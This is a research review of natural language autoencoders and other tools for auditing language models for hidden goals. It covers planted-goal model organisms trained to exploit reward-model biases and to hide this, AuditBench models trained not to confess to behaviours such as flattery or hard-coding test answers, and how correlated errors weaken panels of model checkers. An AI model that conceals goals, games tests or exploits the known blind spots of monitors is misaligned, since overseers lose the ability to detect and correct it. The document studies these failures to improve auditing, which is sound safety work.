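4. A text can identify an activation correctly and be wrong about its role, so a high score does not show that the explanation is faithful.

The paper's example is an explanation with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

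With a real NLA, the three versions would probably score differently. The reconstructor can read English, so "social class" should move its reconstruction towards activations about class, which would usually increase the error. In Anthropic's experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moved the reconstruction far enough to change a rhyme. The paper accepts this but argues that words raise the score by moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not they describe the activation's role correctly.

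This reply is a good reason not to treat the score as proof. An activation that represents bad news in the prompt might lie close to one that represents a decision to soften it, so "deciding to soften bad news" could score well for either. To tell them apart, a researcher could suppress the state and see whether the model becomes blunter. But the reply does not show that claims about an activation's role are usually wrong. If wrong descriptions tend to produce worse reconstructions, the score is still useful evidence, and it is more useful the stronger that tendency is.

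When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic deleted single claims from the translations, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* interprets this to mean that the score rewards closeness to the text, and that true claims are the closest on average. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for claims about what the model is doing.

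Anthropic had conceded much of this when it published the method, and advised readers to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them in other ways. According to the paper, this advice is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most. Researchers can check whether a model planned a rhyme by changing the plan, but they have no known answer to check against for whether a production model has a hidden goal or suspects it is being tested.

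That is a fair criticism of using NLAs as evidence in an audit. It applies less to using them to find leads, since the faulty training data behind the Russian replies were real regardless of what led the researchers to look for them.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit used Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled the similarity between the original activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

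$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations from other texts. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each claim $c$ in an explanation $z$, Dingeto replaced the claim with a false alternative, giving $z_{\neg c}$, and measured the drop:

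$$\Delta\tilde{r}(c) = \tilde{r}(z) - \tilde{r}(z_{\neg c})$$

A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a threshold. For example, if changing a person's name lowers the score from 0.84 to 0.80, the claim is grounded at a threshold of 0.02 but not at 0.05.

The explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, yet only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at the 0.05 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. Rewording the explanations barely affected reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the text and that most of the specific facts are missing from the activation, so the verbalizer makes them up.

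The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is not sensitive. A related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. "Grounded" means only that the reconstructor uses the claim, not that the claim is true.

Another test, from the forum post *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, seems to give the opposite result. It used an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's explanations lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.072. About 90% of those specific claims were false, so reconstruction depended heavily on invented details.

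The two results may be compatible, because Dingeto changed one claim at a time, while the post changed all the specifics in an explanation together. The replaced quotations may also have included the final token, which was especially important in the Gemma test. Several false names could together indicate the right subject even if no single one matters much. But an auditor who took any one of those names as fact would still be misled.

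### Private codes in a small test world

Real text makes it hard to know what an activation contains, so Dingeto also built stories and marketplace scenes from templates with known facts. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. One code used a fact that the subject model had not yet processed, so the words could not have described the activation.

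Dingeto exposed the codes by switching to a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. Where there was a code, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, but true claims remained grounded. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims should have become less grounded too.

This is a realistic version of the worry that an explainer and simulator might both use "city" to mean "capital". But the test world has few words and rigid sentences, so codes may develop more easily there than in ordinary English.

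### Reconstructors from another family

Denamganaï tested for private codes in the released NLAs by exchanging their reconstructors, so that Gemma's read explanations of Qwen's activations and Qwen's read explanations of Gemma's. The study first proved that reconstruction scores cannot rule out such codes. Let AV be the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and $\sigma$ a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for instance by swapping "trademark" and "copyright" throughout. If the verbalizer applies the rule and the reconstructor reverses it, then

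$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV$$

The reconstructions and their score are identical, but a person now reads "copyright" where the original explanation had "trademark". The proof shows that a high score cannot guarantee a readable explanation. It does not show how often training produces such codes.

To find out what readers can learn from real explanations, Denamganaï used a line-up. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account of some aspect of it and up to eight false ones that changed one or two claims. A reader then ranked the accounts using the explanation of a single activation near the end of the conversation. The score $A$ is the share of false accounts ranked below the true one. Some line-ups give away the answer, so Denamganaï also measured a baseline, $A_0$, using an explanation from a different conversation, and reported

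$$\text{gain} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An unrelated judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 0.615 when given the right Qwen explanation and 0.563 when given the wrong one, a gain of 12%. The table shows the gains on 96 conversations with Qwen, both with the true account as first written and with it paraphrased to remove clues in its wording.

| Reader | What it reads | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
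|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek | NLA explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor | NLA explanation | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor | NLA explanation | 18.1% | 7.3% |

For Qwen's explanations, using a reconstructor from the same model family made no measurable difference. Neither reconstructor's gain on the paraphrased accounts was distinguishable from zero, and Gemma's reconstructor was better than Qwen's at identifying which conversation a paraphrased account described. The explanations therefore seem to contain ordinary English that a model from another family can use, and a private code does not explain why readers struggled to tell true accounts from false ones.

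Gemma's explanations gave mixed results. With the original wording, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's explainer and reconstructor shared some conventions. With paraphrased explanations, Qwen's reconstructor gained 18 points more than Gemma's, and Denamganaï could not explain why.

The swapped reconstructors were less independent than their names suggest, because both NLAs were built with Anthropic's recipe, including the warm start. They could therefore describe things in similar ways despite having different base models. DeepSeek is a more independent reader. It gained about twice as much from Gemma's explanations as from Qwen's, but still only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

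A verbalizer can also work on another family's activations. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* used a simple map to convert Qwen feature directions for Gemma's verbalizer. The Gemma verbalizer's explanations were closer to what Qwen's own verbalizer wrote for the same features than to explanations of other features. Researchers can therefore compare explanations across families, but agreement between two similarly trained verbalizers does not show that either is right.

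Denamganaï's line-ups are a hard test for an NLA. One activation near the end of a conversation may no longer hold every detail, and a simple probe trained on the activations also recovered little of what separated true accounts from false ones. Anthropic recommends reading many tokens and looking for repeated themes, which this test did not allow. The explanations worked well for the easier task of identifying a conversation by its general subject, where DeepSeek scored 0.857 with Qwen's explanations.

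### Reporting an influence but not its effect

An auditor could solve nearly all of those line-ups from the transcript, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore added a question that can't be answered from the transcript, which is whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. The model answered multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway.

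A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could tell these cases apart. But the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and no reader of them gained more than 8%. Denamganaï also had to control for a shortcut. A hint that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a judge who knew the right answers could do well without learning anything about the model.

Sood reached a similar result with the same two families in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*. Sood used each NLA's own reconstructor and tested influences such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people chose a certain option. Sood then used a simple word-based classifier to try to recover three facts from the explanations. The scores below are for survey questions, and 0.5 is chance.

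| What the classifier had to recover | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | At least 0.98 |
| The direction of the influence | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the influence changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

On the last question, the explanations were no more useful than the model's answer alone. For claims about what most people chose, a linear probe on Qwen's activations scored 0.86 and the explanations scored 0.58, so the activations held information missing from the explanations. With a biography and a stated preference, the probe scored less than 0.1 higher. A probe trained for one question should beat a general description, so these results don't show that probes are better for an auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask.

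Sood suspected that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting this link. Sood tested this by adding a sentence to 200 explanations per NLA, stating either correctly or incorrectly whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. The correct sentence helped reconstruction no more than the incorrect one, and both were worse than an unrelated sentence. This fits Sood's suspicion, though the reconstructor may also have handled the added sentences badly because they didn't match the usual format.

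Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had found the same gap when they used NLAs to predict behaviour. An auditor who reads that a user expressed an opinion and that the model agreed could easily assume that the two are connected.

Some failures may be caused by the judge rather than the explanation. Sood added a unique word to every explanation from a swayed answer and to none of the others, so a judge that noticed the word would have scored perfectly. The judge model was right only 43% of the time on Qwen and 70.5% on Gemma, and Sood switched to the word-based classifier. DeepSeek passed a similar check in Denamganaï's study, which makes its low scores on the explanations more credible.

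A verbalizer can also add information that the subject never computed. In the discussion of *Trying to use NLAs*, a forum post about how Qwen2.5-7B does arithmetic, one commenter points out that an NLA can do a lot of computation itself. If an activation represents 17, 25 and a plus sign, the verbalizer could write "42" before the subject has added the numbers. The commenter prefers patching experiments because they test which information the subject can use.

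### Proposed remedies

The forum post on Qwen 3.6-27B proposes adding a fact-checking score to the verbalizer's reward. A program finds the names and numbers in each explanation and calculates the share that appear in the source text. If the explanation mentions Jake and 17 but the text contains only Jake, the score is 0.5. Over 800 more training steps, the average score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, and FVE rose from 0.413 to 0.419. Ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time.

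This removes many invented names with little effort, apparently without making reconstruction worse. But the program accepts only exact matches, so the verbalizer can raise its score by copying names from the text or leaving out uncertain ones. The reward also doesn't check claims such as "the model wants to mislead the grader", which contain no name or number to look up. It could even make those claims more dangerous by surrounding them with accurate details.

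Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstructor depended on. The verbalizer raised its score by merging and rearranging sentences, and an independent audit found no improvement in grounding. Dingeto's preferred remedy, RECAP, therefore changes the subject model. It trains the subject to keep chosen facts readable in its activations by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

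where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\theta$ is the subject's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\phi}$ measures how badly a simple classifier predicts the chosen facts $y$ from the activation $h$. The weight $w$ sets how much this second goal matters.

In the small test world, new verbalizers trained on such a subject stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the verbalizer was correct on 44% of the context words it stated, compared with 6% without RECAP. A fresh probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. Even when an adversary added lies to explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% on the ordinary model.

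RECAP has to be part of the subject's training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of further training without it. It also shows only that the activation stores a fact. In Dingeto's tests, altering the activation hardly changed the model's behaviour, so the model may not have been using those facts. Above all, someone has to choose the facts in advance, which is difficult when an audit is meant to find an unknown goal.

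*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a check that works on existing models and reuses the procedure from Anthropic's rabbit experiment. An auditor edits a claim about an activation's role. If the reconstructed activation barely changes, the score doesn't support the claim, so the auditor marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the auditor steers the subject model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

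However, a vector made from the word "penalty" may affect a model just as a prompt mentioning a penalty would, whatever the original activation represented. The paper raises this objection to Anthropic's experiment on rewards for even numbers, and the objection applies equally to the proposed check. A stricter check would also suppress the original activation and test whether the behaviour it supposedly causes goes away.

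## Claude agents auditing a Claude model with a planted goal

Researchers can't check an auditor's claim that a production model has a hidden goal, because they don't know the true answer. To test audits, they train a goal into a model on purpose and call the result a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. Because they know what the goal is, they can score an audit even if the auditor, explainer and judge all come from the same model family as the subject. A mistake those models share about the subject still won't match the planted goal.

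### A goal learned from an invented study

Anthropic's main test uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its planted goal is to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how it learned this goal in two stages. First, its pretraining text included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots). The fictitious paper lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from harmless ones, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

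To win, an auditor's report must establish that the model knows about reward-model biases and is exploiting them. This is the common cause of behaviors such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and noticing those behaviors alone is not enough.

### People and agents in 2025

Human teams played this game first. Three of the four found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But people can play only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample.

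In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had a Claude agent audit a Claude model with a planted goal. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. One agent working alone found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agent using this same task, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

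Those agents relied on the training data. They could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the first autoencoder was just a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such documents might be very rare or absent in a real model's training data.

### Sonnet 4.6 investigates

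For the 2026 audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder and an NLA on generic text that excluded the invented documents. The NLA started from copies of the planted-goal model, as it would in an audit of a production model.

The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers chose it because it had no knowledge of the 2025 paper and so could not recall the answer. Claude had recalled the answer when studying a famous circuit in GPT-2. Depending on the run, Sonnet could talk to the subject, search its training data, use the autoencoder or use the NLA. It then submitted a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded.

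In a typical successful run without training data, Sonnet got the model to show one of its quirks, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. Sonnet then translated activations from across the response and found explanations describing the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". These explanations appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's turn.

The percentages below come from Anthropic's summary for general readers.

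| Training data that Sonnet could search | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| All of it | Success rose |
| Pretraining text only, including the invented documents | No benefit |

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any configuration. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of quirks that Sonnet found, and mainly helped by connecting a quirk to its cause.

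Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the training data. With all the data, Sonnet assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched the data from those stages. With only the pretraining text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the NLA was "almost a distraction" from this strategy. An ordinary search can be better than reading activations when an auditor has the right documents, but in a real audit nobody would know which part of the data to search.

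Even with the NLA, an agent without training data failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{10} \approx 0.75$$

But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong or incomplete, and no answer key to show which one to believe.

### The choice of layer and the verbalizer's memory

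The researchers trained this NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth for Anthropic's Claude NLAs, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor using the usual layer would probably have missed the goal, and in a real audit there would be no earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

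One way to avoid this choice is to read many layers at once. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built an NLA for Qwen3-8B that takes activations from 28 layers. It was better than a single-layer version at detecting concepts injected in an early layer and recovering secret words from six models whose words were easiest to read in early layers.

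Some of the knowledge behind the NLA's success may have come from the verbalizer rather than the activations. The verbalizer was a copy of the planted-goal model, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights. Even if an activation represented only chocolate in a recipe, the verbalizer might have linked it to one of the 52 biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as drawing out the planted-goal model's latent knowledge, which fits this possibility.

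It may not matter for finding the goal whether the information came from the activation or the verbalizer's weights, since both came from the suspect model. But it does matter for any claim that the model was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe. The NLAs trained on the later layer are some evidence against recall from the weights alone, because they presumably started with the same information and did not mention reward models. A more direct test would be to train an NLA from ordinary Haiku 3.5 and give it the same activations. If that NLA also failed to mention reward models, building the explainer from the suspect model would have a clear benefit here, because an unrelated explainer would not have been trained on text about the study either.

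### A rubric that credits internal evidence

Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a modified version of the 2025 rubric. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the old version gave too little credit to reports that used the model's internals, instead of its training data, to show that the model had learned about the biases, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until Opus's grades agreed with theirs, and froze it before Opus graded all the runs.

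The reason for changing the rubric is sensible, since an agent without access to the training data cannot cite it. But the new rubric lets agents cite internals in which the model labels its own behaviour as reward-model bias, which is the kind of evidence an NLA produces. An agent that could only talk to the model might guess the goal correctly and have much less to cite. Some of the gap between 3% and 12–15% may therefore reflect what the rubric counts as proof. Allowing this evidence did not guarantee success, because agents with the sparse autoencoder could also have benefited from it but did not. Grading every report under both rubrics would show how much the change mattered.

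The 22 reports are also weak evidence that the finished rubric is accurate, because the researchers fitted it to those same reports. Grading a second batch by hand after freezing the rubric would be a better test.

Sonnet was the only investigator and Opus the only judge, so the results do not show whether it helped that they belong to the same family as the subject. Sonnet might find text written by another Claude model easier to interpret, or it might accept that text too readily. Running the same audit with an investigator from another developer would help answer this.

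### AuditBench and its 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much broader test. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. One trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the other, KTO, also penalises confessions. These combinations gave 56 models.

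The models needed training against confession. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, models taught from documents at first confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those taught from conversations on about 9%. Training with KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator and audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any of them was correct. It could talk to the model in every run, and in most runs it also had one other tool. The table shows some of the results.

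| Tool added to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer from chosen opening words | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. They outperformed conversation alone only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for them.

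The internal tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. On models taught from documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With KTO, the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points on models taught from documents and by 3.8 on those taught from conversations. AuditBench did not include NLAs. Like the AuditBench models taught from documents, the Haiku model with the planted goal was trained on documents about its biases, so the NLA's success there may not carry over to goals learned in another way.

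Tools that read a model's internals made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

In other cases, the investigator received good evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

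In AuditBench, the investigator and the subject came from different developers, but they were not entirely independent. A Claude model had also written the example conversations that taught the subject its hidden behaviours, and a Claude investigator might more easily recognise behaviour that another Claude model had acted out.

An auditing benchmark also depends on its models actually showing the planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. The success rates above are for the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did. Still, an auditor may miss a planted behaviour because it is weak.

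### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can leave that subject active in unrelated contexts. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of models trained to hide a secret word, where an auditor can list the concepts active at the start of a reply and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation. They report that similar strategies work on the Haiku model with the planted goal. Natural behaviours usually have a cause in the prompt, such as a misleading parameter name, so no active concept looks out of place. This may be why internal tools had helped with planted behaviours but not with the natural ones Karvonen and colleagues tested.

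The training method also affects how easily a quirk can be read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed their quirk about equally often, but the quirks were still much easier to read in some models than in others. Quirks were often harder to read when the researchers worked them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real model would acquire an unwanted habit, than when they added them afterwards. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still.

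According to Wang, Bau and Wallace's *How to train your model organism* (2026), planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. They re-examined 19 models from that collection and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude training can damage a model, which may obscure the planted behaviour. The success rate on planted behaviours could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on natural ones.

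Some of the tool failures on *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted decision rules, may have been caused by damaged models rather than poor tools. Wang and colleagues found that the *Pando* models had lost some of their ability to chat, and that their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. After the models were retrained with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that had recovered the most ability. This complicates a common defence of planted behaviours, also made in *Pando*, that if tools fail even in such a favourable setting, they are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

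Every model in AuditBench and in the 2026 audit had something to find, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a problem in a normal model. In another blind game, Anthropic gave a human auditor and an auditing agent five models. Three had learned to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data, and two were normal. Including normal models tests whether an auditor can recognize one, but two are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

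Anthropic calls its planted-goal game a "toy model of misalignment" and says it interprets the results cautiously. The game's answer is hard to guess, though, which is an advantage over the real cases in which NLAs have helped. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that Anthropic had explained with NLAs, including the replies in Russian, and asked for likely causes. For each behaviour, the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. By contrast, agents without an NLA or training data found the planted goal less than 3% of the time.

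Some of Bazzani and Mossing's tests used facts that a model picks up from text but cannot report well, so nothing had to be planted. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better reading NLA explanations of its own activations than reading the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so explanations of Qwen's activations would help such a capable auditor less.

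These tests also showed that more training does not always make an NLA more useful. All the scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for working out when a book was written. They also got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is closer to what an auditor needs to know.

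## Whether related models share errors or favour each other

A related explainer could mislead an auditor in three ways: by making the same mistakes as the models that check it, by judging its relatives too favourably, or by misreporting on purpose. Researchers can measure shared mistakes by comparing two models' errors on questions with known answers. Measuring favouritism requires related and unrelated judges to grade the same work. Neither comparison would reliably expose deliberate misreporting, because an explainer could report truthfully except in the few cases where the truth would count against it or a relative.

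Most of the evidence comes from models that answer exam questions or grade each other's answers. Much less comes from models that explain activations, so some of the findings may not apply to them.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two models check the same false explanation. Each one wrongly accepts a share $p$ of false explanations, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

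$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

This is the simplest case of a formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) for checkers with different error rates. With $p = 0.2$, independent checkers both miss the error 4% of the time, while checkers with $r = 0.5$ both miss it 12% of the time.

Suppose that half of the explanations in an audit are false and that each checker also rejects 20% of the true ones. If the auditor keeps every explanation that one checker accepts, 20% of the kept explanations will be false. Keeping only those that a second, independent checker also accepts lowers this to about 6%. If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, for both kinds of error, the second checker lowers it only to about 14%.

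Correlation matters more, in relative terms, as checkers improve. Dividing the formula by $p^2$ shows how many times more often both checkers fail than independent ones would:

$$1 + r\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the correlation between two checkers' misses is $r = 0.5$, and each misses 20% of errors, both will miss the same error 3 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If each misses 5%, both will miss the same error 10.5 times as often. Two checkers this accurate will rarely both miss an error, but when one does, the other will miss it too about half the time.

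### Errors within and across families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and a shared base architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different developers and architectures.

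A model's name does not always show which other models it is related to. In a second set of 71 models, one from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An auditor who chooses an outside explainer by its developer could end up with one closely related to the model being audited.

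Later studies measured the correlation between errors directly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested 15 commercial and open models on two sets of benchmark questions. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers on the activations of 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six leading commercial models on picking the better of two answers.

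| Task | Correlation within a family or developer | Correlation across them |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly easy benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging statements from activations | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Picking the better answer | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Related models usually share more errors than unrelated ones, but the difference is small compared with the correlation between unrelated models. Even two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed of their final training did not share all their errors. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

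### Strong models from different developers

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much 130 models' mistakes overlapped, using a score that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time instead, the score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that the overlap rose with ability.

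Recent models fit this trend. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91 to 93% accurate, but Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. The three made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts a panel of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

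For these three judges, the result is about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven families, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, but nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

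These figures are a reason to be cautious about explanations that a panel of models has approved. For example, ten language-model judges preferred the retrained NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. If their errors were as correlated as those of the ten open-weight judges that Hossain and colleagues studied (an average correlation of 0.21), they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

Some of the measured correlation could come from the tests themselves. If a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, every judge that answers correctly will appear to make the same error. If 3% of the reference answers to yes-or-no questions were wrong, and the judges otherwise made independent errors 5% of the time, their measured correlation would be about 0.33. This problem is greatest for the most accurate models, because wrong reference answers make up more of their apparent errors. Difficult questions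 could also cause models to fail together, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation on this benchmark after adjusting for difficulty. Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

The figures are even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

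Strong models do not always make the same errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Most of the models had very similar patterns of deviation, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the study, was only 0.12. An auditor should therefore measure how much the chosen models' errors overlap on the task at hand instead of inferring it from their developers or general ability.

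Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Josef Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers. The pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of the problems, but they all failed on 17 (5.2%), so no way of choosing among their answers could have solved those 17.

Models from different developers can also give similarly misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did so in the moral dilemma where GPT-5.2 broke its own stated principle. One case does not show how often this happens, but an auditor who compared the two explanations would have taken their agreement as evidence that they were accurate.

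### Reading activations does not make errors independent

Gorbett and colleagues used linear probes to test whether checkers that read activations share fewer errors than checkers that read text, which is possible because two models can give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. On average, 9.1% of false statements were accepted by both probes in a pair, compared with 13.3% for the models' written yes-or-no answers, because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25).

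Pairing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

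This is closer to interpretability than a test of exam answers, but each probe used its own model's activations to predict a fact about the world. Two explainers of one subject model would instead be given the same activation, and if it is ambiguous, even unrelated explainers might make the same error.

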